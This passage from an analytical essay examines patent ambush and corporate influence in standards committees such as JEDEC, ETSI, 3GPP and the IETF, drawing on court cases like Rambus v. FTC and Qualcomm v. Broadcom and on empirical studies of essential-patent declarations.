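The commissioners then had to show that the deception had harmed competition. They concluded that if Rambus had been open, JEDEC would have either chosen other technologies or demanded a FRAND promise before adopting Rambus's, but they did not decide which.

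As a remedy, FTC staff wanted Rambus to license its patents free of charge. In February 2007 a majority of the commissioners refused, because the evidence was too weak to show that JEDEC would have picked something else without the deception. They instead capped royalties at 0.25% for SDRAM and 0.5% for DDR for three years, and at zero after that. Majoras wrote in *Opinion of the Commission on Remedy* that the FTC had not found a sufficient link between the deception and DDR2, the next JEDEC standard.

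The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned both the finding and the caps in *Rambus Inc. v. F.T.C.* (2008). Under the US Sherman Act, a company may hold a monopoly, but it may not gain or keep one by conduct that harms competition. The three judges tested each of the possible outcomes the FTC had identified against that rule.

If JEDEC would have chosen other technologies with full information, Rambus's silence shut those technologies out, and the judges assumed that this would be illegal.

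Now suppose JEDEC would have kept Rambus's technologies and obtained a licensing promise. No rival would have lost anything, since the same technologies would have won. Only the price would have differed, because Rambus had made no promise limiting what it could charge once manufacturers depended on the standard. The judges cited *NYNEX v. Discon*, a 1998 Supreme Court case about a telephone monopoly accused of misleading regulators to raise its rates. The Court held that higher prices obtained by deception do not by themselves harm competition.

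The FTC had to prove its case, but its lawyer confirmed at the hearing that the agency couldn't say which outcome was more likely. Rambus would have broken the Sherman Act in only one of them, so the finding failed.

The judges also had "serious concerns" about the evidence of deception. Both sides agreed that when Rambus attended its last meeting, it held no patent essential to any JEDEC standard. The FTC's case therefore seemed to depend on a duty to reveal unfiled amendments, and the written policy did not mention one. The judges doubted that the 1995 survey had triggered any duty to disclose. At the next meeting, only the company presenting the results had disclosed anything.

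### Arguments over the ruling

The FTC asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing in its *Petition of Respondent Federal Trade Commission for Rehearing En Banc* that the judges had demanded too much proof. In *United States v. Microsoft*, in 2001, the same court had asked only whether the conduct "reasonably appears capable of making a significant contribution" to a monopoly. Because nobody can know what would have happened without that conduct, the court had made the wrongdoer bear the uncertainty. In the Rambus case, the judges assumed that the company's silence had made the adoption of its technologies somewhat more likely. That assumption comes close to satisfying the Microsoft test, which their opinion never applied.

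The petition also argued that the telephone case was different. The telephone company already had a lawful monopoly when it misled its regulators, but Rambus had no monopoly until the industry adopted the standard. Before that, technologies competed partly on the price of a licence. A method with a hidden royalty had an unfair advantage over a free one, like a bidder allowed to leave part of its price out of the bid.

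I think the most damaging objection is that JEDEC's own rules barred the committee from adopting a patented method without a licensing promise. If Rambus would have refused to make one, JEDEC would have had to choose another technology, and the outcome in which only the price changed could not have happened. Rambus's resignation letter had warned that its licensing terms "may not be consistent" with those of standards bodies. In a separate FTC statement on the penalty, Harbour rejected Rambus's claim that it would have made the promise, pointing out that the company's main goal was to sell RDRAM.

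Rambus replied that a firm choosing between reasonable royalties and none would take the royalties. This is plausible, and a majority of the commissioners did not order free licences because they were not confident enough that it was false.

The ruling has a reasonable defence. The Microsoft test requires less proof that conduct contributed to a monopoly, but a higher price still doesn't count as harm to rivals. The judges also warned against using antitrust law as a general means of enforcing disclosure rules, particularly rules as unclear as JEDEC's. Without that limit, any broken promise on a committee might become a monopoly case. But the Federal Circuit had already thrown out the fraud verdict because it found nothing that Rambus was obliged to disclose, so the two rulings left chip makers with few ways to challenge the overcharge.

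The judges' other argument is much weaker. They expected high royalties to attract rival technologies and so increase competition. Updegrove (2008), in *Rambus Ruling Overturned*, replied that companies join a standard in order to give up incompatible alternatives. Updegrove is not neutral, since he is a lawyer who had filed briefs in the litigation defending the standards system, but he is right that an outsider can't simply offer computer makers a cheaper chip that doesn't fit.

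Tallman defends the result but thinks the FTC overlooked a stronger argument. Because Rambus could follow the drafts, it filed tailored claims one to three years earlier than if it had waited for the published DDR standard. Its four patents were all due to expire in April 2010 no matter when it obtained them, so earlier claims meant more years of royalties. This harm would exist even if JEDEC would have made the same choices anyway. But outsiders could also obtain JEDEC's minutes, so Rambus might have learned much of the same information without being a member.

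The Supreme Court declined to hear the FTC's appeal in 2009, and American law on patent ambush remains unsettled. In 2007, another federal appeals court held in *Broadcom v. Qualcomm* that a firm can break antitrust law by making a false licensing promise that a standards body relies on. The D.C. Circuit said that reasoning would conflict with the telephone case if it rested only on higher prices.

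### The European settlement

EU law prohibits a dominant company from charging excessive prices, but Tallman notes that it does not address how the company became dominant. The overcharge that the D.C. Circuit considered outside US antitrust law was therefore the obvious basis for a European case. In 2007 the European Commission formally accused Rambus of demanding higher royalties than it could have charged without its deception at JEDEC.

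Rambus offered to cap its royalties, and on 9 December 2009 the Commission accepted the commitments and closed the case. Manufacturers thus got in Europe the kind of limit that the American court had struck down. The settlement bound Rambus without a finding that it had broken the law, so the accusation of patent ambush remained undecided.

### How far Rambus steered the committee

Rambus plainly intended to collect royalties on a standard that its competitors thought they were designing for themselves. The surviving e-mails show this, even though Rambus began destroying documents in 1998, partly, a court found, to get rid of material that could hurt it in litigation. But the committee was not doing what Rambus wanted, which was for the industry to buy RDRAM. Rambus even voted against the programmable features on which it later claimed royalties. For the most part, it fitted its patents to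 the standard rather than steering the standard towards its patents.

A firm has steered a committee only if informed, disinterested members would have chosen differently. Crisp's remark about a problem JEDEC could "easily work around" is good evidence that alternatives existed, since he had no reason to exaggerate their merits to his own managers. The FTC's findings on the alternatives depended partly on who had the burden of proof. Its administrative judge found that the agency had failed to prove that any alternative was viable, while the commissioners found that Rambus had failed to prove that the alternatives were more expensive or always technically worse.

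JEDEC's members had financial interests of their own. Many made chips and would have paid the royalties, and by 2006 four manufacturers had pleaded guilty in a separate price-fixing investigation. Such a committee might have rejected a better method to avoid paying for it. So even proof that JEDEC would have switched methods would not show that Rambus had left the industry with a worse chip.

By 2003, Rambus had revealed its patents and its royalty claims were in open litigation, but JEDEC's draft for DDR2 still contained all four technologies. This doesn't settle the matter, because members may have kept them either because they worked best or because breaking with the earlier chips would have cost more than the royalties.

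## Why disclosure rules fail, and patents filed while a standard is drafted

Rambus won in court partly because JEDEC's patent policy was vague. Many other standards bodies follow a model that began at ETSI in the early 1990s, after a dispute over patents on GSM, the second-generation mobile-phone standard (Bekkers, Bongard and Nuvolari, 2011, *An empirical study on the determinants of essential patent claims*). Like the ISO and IEC rule, it calls for members to report relevant patents they know of. A member that proposes a method must also, in good faith, point out any patents that might cover it.

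A disclosure rule has to specify who must disclose, which patents count, when firms must disclose them, how hard they must search, and what a firm loses if it stays silent. Rules have failed on each of these points, sometimes through bad faith and sometimes because compliance was harder than it looked.

### Who has to disclose

The lightest disclosure rule binds only firms that make technical proposals, so a firm can attend meetings and say nothing while others propose methods that its patents cover. The limit seems fair because a firm usually knows whether it has patented its own idea.

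Qualcomm, the American chip maker, defended its conduct on the video compression standard H.264 in roughly this way. The Joint Video Team, a project of ISO, IEC and the UN's telecommunications agency, wrote the standard and wanted a basic version that anyone could use royalty-free. Qualcomm owned two video patents from the mid-1990s and didn't mention either to the team before the team published the standard in May 2003. In October 2005, Qualcomm sued a rival, Broadcom, for making products that followed H.264.

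The team's rules required a patent form with every technical proposal and "encouraged" everyone else to disclose as soon as possible, on a best-effort basis. Qualcomm argued that encouragement isn't a duty. In the Federal Circuit's *Qualcomm Incorporated v. Broadcom Corporation* (2008), Judge Sharon Prost, who had dissented in the Rambus case, disagreed and read "encouraged" as referring to how soon members should disclose. Qualcomm admitted that it had made no effort to disclose. There was also good evidence that members thought disclosure was compulsory, including testimony that the chairman discussed the policy at every meeting.

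A duty on participants is only useful if others can find out who took part. For most of the trial, Qualcomm denied that it had joined the team's work before the standard was published. Broadcom had found one public document suggesting otherwise, a December 2002 membership list with a Qualcomm employee's e-mail address. Near the end of the trial, a Qualcomm witness admitted to having e-mails that the company had said did not exist. Qualcomm later handed over more than 200,000 more pages, which showed that it had taken part from January 2002.

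Bekkers and colleagues point out that a standards body has no legal relationship with firms that never join, so it can ask them for a licence but cannot make them disclose anything.

### Which patents count

In both the Rambus and Qualcomm cases, the Federal Circuit held that members had to disclose patents that "reasonably might be necessary" to follow the standard. Qualcomm wanted the duty limited to patents that were actually necessary, because the jury had found that Broadcom's H.264 products didn't infringe Qualcomm's patents.

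The judges noted that Qualcomm had sued Broadcom because Broadcom's products followed H.264. Under the narrower test, a firm could keep quiet, sue everyone who used the standard, and, if it lost, defend its silence by saying that the standard had never required its patents.

Pending applications raise a different problem, because the committee usually can't look them up. Bekkers and colleagues note that an application typically takes a year or more to become public. Nokia made use of this delay, deliberately or not, in the dispute that led to the Federal Circuit's decision in *Core Wireless Licensing v. Apple Inc* (2018).

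In 1997 and 1998, ETSI was deciding how GPRS, an early mobile data service, should allow for the time a radio signal takes to travel between phone and base station. A Nokia engineer proposed a solution. Nokia filed a Finnish patent application on the idea at about the same time without telling ETSI, according to *Core Wireless Licensing v. Apple Inc*, a case note by the law firm Knobbe Martens. The committee preferred a proposal from Ericsson. Nokia's patent later passed to Core Wireless, a licensing company, which sued Apple, and a jury found that Apple had infringed it.

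Core Wireless argued that Finnish law had kept the patent application confidential. The law firm Thompson Coburn reports that the judges rejected this because ETSI's policy covered confidential applications too. The duty to disclose also applied to a member whose proposal failed, according to a summary on the legal site JD Supra.

Neither ruling closes the loophole Rambus used, because a member can disclose its application on time and still change the claims the following week.

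### When to disclose

ETSI adopted the GPRS standard in June 1998. Nokia disclosed its patent application in July 2002, according to the Essential Patent Blog, too late for the committee to use the information. The Federal Circuit held that Nokia should have disclosed it by the date of adoption. But a federal court in Texas found no late disclosure in *PanOptis v. Apple* (2021), another dispute involving patents declared to ETSI.

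Late disclosure is common. Bekkers and colleagues studied 752 American patents that firms had declared essential to W-CDMA, a third-generation mobile standard whose first version appeared in March 2000. On average, owners declared a patent seven years after applying for it. Old patents raise that average, because nobody could have declared them before the standard existed. But owners still took more than five years to declare patents they applied for in 1998, the year ETSI chose the basic technology, so they typically declared them around 2003.

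Firms have a reasonable excuse for declaring patents late, because until the text is final they can't be sure which of their patents the standard will require. But a committee needs to know before it chooses a method. Declarations that arrive three years after publication can help manufacturers work out whom to pay, but they are too late to help the committee choose a method that avoids those payments.

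### How hard to search

Most disclosure rules cover only patents that a member knows about. In 1992 the Video Electronics Standards Association (VESA) approved the VL-bus, a connection between a computer's processor and devices such as the hard disk and the display. When voting, Dell's representative certified that he knew of no patent the design would violate. Dell had obtained such a patent the year before. According to the FTC, manufacturers had sold more than 1.4 million computers with the VL-bus by the time Dell began telling them they were infringing its patent.

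Dell settled without admitting to breaking the law, and the FTC made the settlement final in 1996. The agency had evidence that VESA would have chosen a different, patent-free design if it had known about Dell's patent. In the Rambus case, the FTC never established that JEDEC would have done the same.

But the FTC left open whether companies must search their patents for conflicts. It faulted Dell for failing "to act in good faith to identify and disclose patent conflicts", which suggests a duty to search. In the same statement, though, FTC commissioners said the order created no general duty to search and no liability for inadvertent mistakes. Mary Azcuenaga, the only commissioner who voted against the settlement, objected that the agency hadn't accused Dell of misleading VESA on purpose and hadn't explained what it was accusing Dell of instead. She had a point, because a company lawyer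 reading the order could not tell how much searching was enough.

A full patent search is expensive because an expert has to compare every claim of each patent with the text of the standard, which Bekkers and colleagues say can run to 10,000 pages. Motorola alone owned more than 4,000 patents in the fields relevant to W-CDMA. Understandably, standards bodies ask members to disclose only the patents they know about, but this lets a firm avoid disclosure by sending an engineer who knows nothing about its patents.

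### What silence costs

American courts and the FTC have generally penalized the owner by barring it from enforcing the patent against products that follow the standard. Dell accepted this penalty for the VL-bus. The trial judge in the Qualcomm case made Qualcomm's two patents unenforceable for any use, but the Federal Circuit found this too broad and limited the order to H.264 products.

A penalty this mild may not discourage much concealment. The owner of the smoke-chamber patent in the earlier example could charge $0.50 an alarm before the committee's vote and $5.00 after it. If the owner keeps quiet, it collects $5.00 unless somebody proves the concealment in court, in which case it gets nothing. Ignoring legal costs, silence earns more on average than disclosure unless the chance of getting caught is above 90%. Disclosure could also earn the owner less than $0.50, because a committee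 that knows about the patent may choose the free chamber, leaving the owner with nothing.

Besides losing its royalties, Qualcomm had to pay Broadcom's legal fees, and a magistrate judge referred six of its lawyers to the State Bar of California. But the referral was for misconduct in the lawsuit, and the fee award was based partly on that misconduct. A firm that kept quiet about its patents in the committee but behaved properly in court might face a lighter penalty.

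The penalty is also slow and uncertain. In the Nokia case, the Federal Circuit sent the dispute back to the trial court because the earlier judgment might have rested on the view that Nokia's silence did no unfair harm, since ETSI had chosen Ericsson's method. The trial judge held the patent unenforceable in *Conversant Wireless Licensing S.A.R.L. v. Apple, Inc.* (N.D. Cal. 2019), almost 21 years after ETSI adopted the standard. The owner, by then called Conversant, appealed again.

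### Vague declarations and padded ones

Conversant (2019) pointed out in its appeal brief that Nokia had made a blanket FRAND commitment to ETSI in January 1997. A firm that makes a blanket disclosure says that it may own relevant patents and will license them, without naming any. Some standards bodies accept this, which saves a firm with thousands of patents a great deal of searching and gives the committee some assurance that no owner will refuse a licence.

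When a firm discloses its patents only vaguely, the committee doesn't learn which features they cover, so it can't design around them or ask whether a patented feature is worth its price. Vagueness is most useful to the owner of a weak patent, because members who knew which patent it was could look for a substitute or for evidence that it was invalid. A manufacturer that mainly wants to sell its own products without interference also loses little by being vague, while a firm that depends on royalties eventually has to name its patents to get paid.

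The W-CDMA declarations fit this expectation. InterDigital, which earns its money from licensing, had named 94 of its 219 patents in the relevant fields as essential, or 43%. Qualcomm had named 26% of its patents, Ericsson 5% and Motorola 1%. These figures don't prove the expectation, because specialists may have concentrated their research on the standard.

Firms can also declare too many patents. ETSI publishes its members' declarations without checking whether the patents are essential. When Bekkers and colleagues downloaded its database in March 2008, it contained 18,738 patents, and they had to clean up errors and duplicates before using it.

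Declaring too many patents as essential costs little and can be profitable. Bekkers and colleagues cite an estimate that royalties came to about 12% of the wholesale price of a W-CDMA phone, but that firms with reasonably strong patents of their own paid around 8% because they could trade licences. Declaring more patents may help a firm negotiate such trades. A manufacturer may also pay for a patent it doubts is essential, because proving otherwise in court costs more.

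The penalties for failing to disclose a patent add to the problem. A lawyer who has read the Qualcomm and Nokia rulings knows that leaving out a patent may make it worthless, while listing an irrelevant one usually has no consequences. The safe course is to declare everything that might conceivably matter. If every member does this, a committee gets thousands of entries and can't tell which ones are relevant.

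### Writing claims to fit the draft

A firm that helps write a standard can also make its patents match the text. Suppose the smoke-alarm committee is about to discuss the angle of the air vents in the chamber. A week before the meeting, a manufacturer files a patent application that describes vents at a range of angles and claims those at 30 degrees. It then submits a paper proposing 30 degrees.

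At the meeting, the committee settles on 45 degrees because a rival's tests support it. The manufacturer can then do what Rambus did and amend its claims to include that angle, which its original description covered. If the committee changes the angle again after the patent issues, the manufacturer can file a continuation, a further application based on the same description, as long as it has kept an earlier application pending.

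Kang (2014), in *Patents in Standards and Innovation*, cites a 2012 study by Berger and others which found that owners amend patents they later declare essential more often than they amend comparable patents. Kang also cites earlier work on using continuations for this purpose.

A firm can seek patents on ideas discussed for a standard without proposing anything itself. Papers for 3GPP meetings are available online, so engineers who stay at home can read them, combine two firms' ideas and file an application on the combination. Kang quotes no rule against this, and at the time patent examiners did not treat the meeting papers as earlier published work that could defeat an application. The former head of a large company's research laboratory described sending staff to meetings and having them combine what others had said into patent applications in the hotel room afterwards. Kang also heard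 of examiners receiving four identical early applications from different firms on the same day.

These habits can make a standard worse as well as more expensive. In 2010 Dirk Weiler, who chaired ETSI's committee on patents, warned of the risk of "complicating the solutions just for getting patented technology into the standard".

### Merit against involvement

Firms active in a committee own many of the patents in its standards. They may have steered the text towards their patents, or they may do more of the useful research, since an engineer who spends years on a committee's problems is likely to solve some of them.

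Bekkers and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations. They compared the 752 declared W-CDMA patents with about 9,600 undeclared patents, chosen at random from the same technical fields and period. They measured a patent's technical significance by how often later patents cited it, divided by the average for patents filed in the same year. They measured the owner's involvement by the number of 3GPP work items (new features under development) the firm had agreed to support, and by the firm's voting weight at ETSI, which ranged from 1 to 45 according to telecoms revenue.

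A patent's merit and its owner's involvement in standardization both affected whether the owner declared it essential, but involvement mattered more. In the simplest model, an increase of one standard deviation in a patent's citations multiplied the odds of declaration by about 1.3. The same increase in the work items its owner supported multiplied the odds by about 2.5, and in the owner's voting weight by about 2.6.

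The difference shrinks when the model also accounts for the firm's research spending, sales and number of employees. The multipliers are then about 1.3 for citations, 1.8 for work items and 1.7 for voting weight. The remaining gap between citations and voting weight is small enough to be due to chance.

The study's measurements also tend to overstate the effect of involvement. Citations are a rough measure of quality, so some of the effect of quality tends to be attributed to involvement where the two go together. A firm's work items partly reflect its technical ability, as Bekkers and colleagues acknowledge. Voting weight is less open to this objection, but a firm with large telecoms revenue probably does more telecoms research too. The study also counted patents that firms had declared, so part of the effect could come from active members declaring more of their patents.

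Qualcomm's patents are the best evidence that merit can be enough. Qualcomm owned 208 of the 752 patents, more than any other firm, and later patents cited them far more than average. But it wasn't an active participant at ETSI when the committee chose the technology. When Bekkers and colleagues left Qualcomm's patents out of the analysis, citations mattered less and involvement mattered more for the remaining firms.

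### Engineers who attend the meetings

Comparing whole companies can't show whether attending meetings makes a difference, because companies that attend differ in many other ways. *Determinants of Essential Intellectual Property Rights for Wireless Communications Standards* (Kang and Motohashi, 2012) looks at individual inventors instead. It matches the inventors named on 30,334 American patent applications from InterDigital, Nokia, Qualcomm and Samsung to the attendance lists of RAN1, the 3GPP group that specifies the radio signal. About 280 people appear in both.

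The firms were about three times as likely to declare a patent essential if one of its inventors had attended a standards meeting. This held within each of the four companies, so the pattern doesn't arise just because some firms both attend more and declare more. But the attendees' patents also received more citations from other patents, which suggests that companies send their better engineers, or at least those who work on the most important problems. Much of the threefold difference could therefore be innocent.

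A follow-up in Kang's thesis compares only patents by people who attended meetings at some point, divided into those from before the inventor's first meeting, during the years of attendance, and after the last meeting. Kang reasoned that engineers who have stopped attending still understand the standard but can no longer bargain for their inventions. If patents from the years of attendance are more likely to become essential than later ones, bargaining is probably the cause.

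The two manufacturers, Nokia and Samsung, were clearly more likely to declare patents from the years of attendance. The difference was smaller and less consistent for InterDigital and Qualcomm, which depend more on licensing.

This design does more than the first to rule out the idea that attendees are just better inventors, because everyone in the comparison attended. But a change of job could still explain the result. Kang suggests that a manufacturer's delegates may go back to their ordinary research when they leave the committee. Their later patents would then have less to do with the standard, and fewer would become essential even without any bargaining.

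### The week before a meeting

In another part of the thesis, written with Rudi Bekkers, Kang compared the dates of 77 RAN1 meetings between January 1999 and February 2010 with the filing dates of patents that firms later declared essential. The figures below are patents filed per week.

| Who filed | Seven days before a meeting | During a meeting | All other times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers attending the meeting | 4.2 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
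| Their colleagues who stayed at home | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Firms that sent nobody | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The seven-day periods make up about 13% of the time covered but contain 28% of the patents. Firms that sent nobody filed most during the meetings, when they could read and recombine other firms' papers.

Some of the rush to file patents before meetings happens simply because people finish work just before deadlines. A firm that presents an invention before filing an application also risks losing the right to a patent in many countries, so a careful company would file first even if its engineers thought only about making a better phone.

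Kang and Bekkers then took 14,524 American patents and applications by people who had attended meetings and checked which ones the owners later declared essential. Their figures imply that a patent filed between meetings had about a 6% chance of being declared essential, while one filed in the week before a meeting had almost a 10% chance. Patents filed during a meeting had no significant advantage. The advantage of filing in the week before remained after they accounted for citations and the size of the owner's patent portfolio. But their sample included these engineers' patents on all subjects. A patent filed days before a radio meeting is more likely to be about radio, which could explain at least some of the difference.

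Essential patents that attendees filed just before or during a meeting received significantly fewer citations than those they filed at other times. This is the best evidence that firms were not merely rushing to protect good ideas before presenting them, because rushing would not obviously make the ideas less important. Kang and Bekkers conclude that some firms file minor patents to get them into the standard.

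That conclusion is plausible but not certain. A committee also needs small repairs, such as a better way to signal an error, and these can be necessary without attracting many citations. Later patents also cited these last-minute patents more than they cited ordinary patents in the same fields. Settling the question would require going through the minutes, finding the alternatives the group rejected and testing whether they would have worked as well, which none of these studies did.

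Large manufacturers were the most likely to file patents just before meetings, particularly the European firms that had dominated GSM. South Korean firms also did it often, while companies that mainly sell technology or licences did it less. This does not fit well with the common view that firms without products are the main abusers of patents in standards. The manufacturers had the most engineers at the meetings and the most experience of how the committee worked.

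Better disclosure might not have stopped them, because other members could often guess that a proposal came with a patent. Bekkers and colleagues describe small groups of delegates who know each other well, often as friends, and who make most of the minor technical decisions. The researchers think these delegates probably let each other's trivial patents through, expecting the same in return. Everyone in the group gains from such a deal, and the cost falls on manufacturers with no patents to trade and on people who buy phones.

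## How influence works inside a committee

A firm that files a patent the week before a meeting still has to persuade the other delegates to adopt its method. It can lawfully send more engineers than its rivals, write the first draft, get an employee elected chair, settle positions with allies in advance, or back another firm's proposal in return for support. Committees depend on most of these practices because they need people to attend, write drafts and run meetings.

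### Turning up and writing the first draft

More than 1,500 people attended one week of 3GPP radio meetings in Bengaluru in August 2025, according to TelecomTV's *Running towards Rel-19 freeze* (2025). *The process and data behind standard setting in wireless communications* (Gupta, 2013), an early draft by a Qualcomm employee, describes how firms' papers go online only a few days before such a meeting. Unlike a firm with one delegate, a firm with thirty can read them all in time and have someone ready to object, and so force a revision, in every discussion that matters to it.

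A small share of member firms does much of the work. *Committee Composition and Networking in Standard Setting* (Bar and Leiponen, 2013) reports that 3GPP had more than 300 member firms in 2000, but only 62 of them backed a new feature over the next four years. In 2001 and 2002, Ericsson submitted 364 change requests, which are formal proposals to alter a largely written specification. Nokia submitted 244 and Motorola 169. These counts come from *Clubs and Standards* (Leiponen, 2005). Leiponen thinks most of the other members came to learn what the leading firms were planning.

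The firm that proposes a feature probably has the most say over its content and who joins the work, though Bar and Leiponen assume this and don't measure it. Once a specification is about 80% complete, anyone who wants to change it needs an approved change request. The original drafter's choices therefore stand unless someone has the time and support to overturn them.

Some kinds of firms are more likely than others to join standards bodies. *Why Do R&D-Intensive Firms Participate in Standards Organizations?* (Baron, Li and Nasirov, 2019) matched 1,609 of the world's biggest spenders on research to the membership lists of 177 standards bodies for 2010 to 2014. Firms that spent more on research joined more bodies. But in estimates meant to isolate the effect of the spending itself, higher spending increased membership only among firms with many patents per employee and reduced it among the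 others. Firms with strong product brands tended to join bodies that promote finished standards and have less say over the text.

The same researchers also looked at patent boxes, which are tax breaks on income from patents. Where these made patents more valuable, research-heavy firms joined more standards bodies. Firms that rely on patent income are therefore likely to make up a larger share of a committee than of the industry as a whole, even before anyone makes a proposal. The study covers only very large firms, though, and Qualcomm helped fund the research centre behind the membership data.

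### Agreeing positions outside the committee

Firms can also do much of the negotiating outside the committee. In 2002 Motorola belonged to at least 35 wireless technology organisations, including 3GPP itself. Many were industry clubs that its competitors had helped found. Leiponen estimates that fees, travel and staff time could cost a large firm millions of dollars a year for each one.

Members of a club can draft a proposal, settle their differences and line up supporters before submitting it to 3GPP. This speeds up the committee's work and may remove technical mistakes, but firms outside the club first see the proposal after several large companies have agreed on it. Clubs often open membership to everyone later, though by then the founders may have set the agenda and written rules that protect their own position.

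Leiponen compared 122 of 3GPP's member firms, which held an average of five memberships each, counting 3GPP. One additional membership outside 3GPP was associated with about 25% more chair and vice-chair posts. The approval rate for the firm's change requests was also up to 10 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 21%. These estimates control for firm size, industry, patents and private alliances. Private alliances had no clear effect on either outcome.

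That comparison can't show that club membership causes influence. A company with a capable standards department will probably join more clubs and win more votes. Leiponen returned to the question in *Competing through cooperation* (2008), tracking the same firms over time, which makes it easier to tell whether membership or influence came first. Firms that took part in outside consortia contributed more to new specifications at 3GPP. Firms that had become central to the committees' work were more successful in changing specifications already under way. Leiponen recommended that policymakers keep the consortia open and their fees affordable for small firms.

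### Choosing partners and trading support

3GPP requires four backers for a new feature, which gives firms a reason to build relationships with one another. Bar and Leiponen studied 44 firms' decisions on whether to back each of 64 radio features between 2000 and 2003. They treated two firms as connected once both had backed the same feature, and calculated how each decision would change a firm's connections.

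On average, a firm backed a proposal 12% of the time. Each backer it had never worked with lowered that probability by about 11 percentage points. Each additional firm it would reach indirectly, as a partner of a partner, raised the probability by about 0.8 points. At those rates, an unfamiliar backer has to bring about 13 new indirect contacts to offset that drop, or about nine in the researchers' other main model. In practice, firms stayed with familiar partners, except when a new partner was very well connected.

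Bar and Leiponen controlled for fixed differences between firms and between proposals, and got similar results when they used randomly drawn committees to account for firms deciding at the same time. However, they had no record of proposals that failed to find four backers, so their data would not include an idea that was dropped because its proposer had no allies in the group.

They also found some evidence that firms preferred to back proposals from companies whose patents were unlike their own. They read this as a sign that firms join committees to learn from each other and combine skills. Trading support is also easiest between such firms, because two firms can only swap votes if they care about different things.

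Suppose five alarm makers sit on a committee, and three of them each want a different clause that would earn its sponsor $5 million and cost each of the other four makers $1.5 million. Each clause would lose 4 to 1 on its own. If the three sponsors agree to support all three clauses, each gains $2 million, and the two other makers lose $4.5 million each. Together, the five makers lose $3 million. A 71% voting threshold would block three sponsors but not four. With four sponsors and four clauses, each sponsor would still gain $0.5 million, while the fifth maker would lose $6 million.

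If each clause cost each of the other makers only $1 million, the same trade would leave the industry better off, because worthwhile clauses that would have lost separately would pass. Whether a trade harms a standard therefore depends on what the clauses cost people outside the bargain, including customers.

There is little proof that such trades happen, since nobody records them in the minutes. RCR Wireless, a trade publication, describes 3GPP specifications as often a mixture of several companies' ideas after countless hours of compromise, but honest engineers who combined the best parts of rival designs would produce the same result. Bekkers and colleagues raised the suspicion that friendly delegates let each other's minor patents through, which is plausible but largely untested.

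### Who becomes chair

A chair decides which papers the group discusses and in what order, and whether it has reached consensus. Most chairs work for a company with an interest in the outcome. 3GPP (2025) reported that members had settled 17 of its 18 chair posts and 30 of its 38 vice-chair posts that year.

Baron and Kanevskaia (2021), in *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations*, asked whether people get leadership posts because of who they are or because of who employs them. They collected about 310,000 attendance records from 3GPP and the IETF. Between 2014 and 2017, the 20 most active companies supplied 52% of the people at 3GPP meetings but held 82% of the chair positions.

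The researchers compared each new chair or vice-chair of an existing group with everyone else who had attended in the previous year. They identified Cisco, Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia and Qualcomm as the main competitors for leadership. At 3GPP, the odds of appointment for an employee of one of these five companies were about 3.6 times those for someone from a company outside the top 20. Adjusting for the person's own patents and attendance reduced the ratio to about 2.1, and neither of the two estimates behind that figure was statistically significant. Adjusting also for how heavily the employer took part in standards work reduced it to about 1.25. By contrast, each working-group meeting a person had attended in the previous year was associated with 77% higher odds of appointment.

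Baron and Kanevskaia conclude that individual experience matters most. That fairly describes how groups choose, but it is weaker evidence of whether a company can buy the post. Engineers gain experience by attending meetings on their employer's time and budget, so controlling for attendance removes part of the employer's influence from the estimate. The researchers acknowledge this but argue that engineers keep their experience when they change jobs. That is true, though a rich company can also hire people who already have it. The 3GPP estimates rest on only 110 appointments, too few to rule out a moderate advantage, and Qualcomm and Intel were among the research centre's sponsors.

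The IETF result is more surprising because nobody there needs a company's backing, yet employees of the five leading companies had about twice the odds of those from the other 15 large participants, even with every control included. One likely reason is that the IETF has no rule about balance. At 3GPP, by contrast, members elect chairs by secret ballot, and a group's chair and vice-chair can't come from the same region or group of companies unless nobody else is available.

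None of this measures what chairs do in office. They must be impartial, and a group that thought its chair was openly helping their employer could appeal or vote the chair out. A chair can still help their employer in ways that are hard to object to, such as putting a rival's paper at the end of a crowded agenda or asking for another round of tests.

### TruePosition's complaint

In 2011 TruePosition, an American company that sold equipment for locating mobile phones, sued its competitors Ericsson, Qualcomm and Alcatel-Lucent, along with ETSI and 3GPP, in a federal court in Pennsylvania. It alleged that the three firms had abused their employees' positions in 3GPP to delay its location method, while the method they preferred went into the 4G standard.

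In January 2012 the court dismissed the first version of the complaint because it contained too little to suggest that the three firms had agreed to act together. Later that year the court allowed an amended version to proceed, and the parties eventually settled. Baron and Kanevskaia note that the governing bodies of ETSI and 3GPP had not considered the chair's decisions contrary to their procedures.

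The case was hard to prove because three companies that each want to keep out a competitor's method will object to the same papers and support the same delays, whether or not they have discussed it. Most complaints of this kind face the same problem. Antitrust law punishes the agreement, but the minutes of a meeting show only the objections. Showing that the firms had steered the standard would have required separate evidence that informed members without a stake would have included TruePosition's method at the time. A settlement leaves open both whether the firms had an agreement and whether they steered the standard.

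### What disagreement costs

A consensus rule lets a determined minority hold up a proposal, and members rarely have an easy way to compensate each other for conceding. In *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, Farrell and Simcoe model the result as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give up.

Suppose two alarm makers back rival smoke tests. Each would earn $10 million if its own test won and $4 million if the other's did, and each loses $1 million for every month of deadlock. In the simplest version, where both know all these figures, each firm has about a one-in-six chance of giving up in any month, which is the $1 million monthly cost divided by the $6 million difference between winning and losing. The deadlock then lasts three months and costs each firm $3 million on average, which they would have saved by tossing a coin on the first day.

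Waiting is more likely than a coin toss to select the better proposal if the better test is worth more to its sponsor, because that sponsor will usually hold out longer. Farrell and Simcoe show that either method can be better overall, and that a neutral person who breaks deadlocks can improve on both, even without knowing which proposal is better. Reducing what the winner gains shortens deadlocks. In the example, if winning were worth only $2 million more than losing, the average deadlock would last one month.

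*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2012) tested a related model on the IETF, whose output of standards slowed between 1993 and 2003 as the internet became commercial, and linked the slowdown to conflicts over which participants would gain. Delay is usually a by-product of rivalry, but it can also be the aim. A manufacturer whose existing products would fail a new test benefits from every month the committee can't agree on one.

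### The choice of codes for 5G

In 2016, 3GPP's radio group had to choose the error-correcting codes for 5G. These codes add extra bits to a message so the receiver can correct errors caused by a weak signal. Phones had used turbo codes for data in 3G and 4G, and some firms wanted to keep an improved version. Qualcomm and others favoured low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, which date from the early 1960s. Huawei had invested heavily in polar codes, a much newer invention.

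The group settled the matter over two meetings that autumn. It chose LDPC codes for data and polar codes for the short control messages that tell a phone when and how to send and receive. The outcome looks like a bargain, since each of the two new candidates won something, but there was also a good engineering case for the split. LDPC decoders can process many bits at once, which suits very fast connections, and polar codes perform well on short messages.

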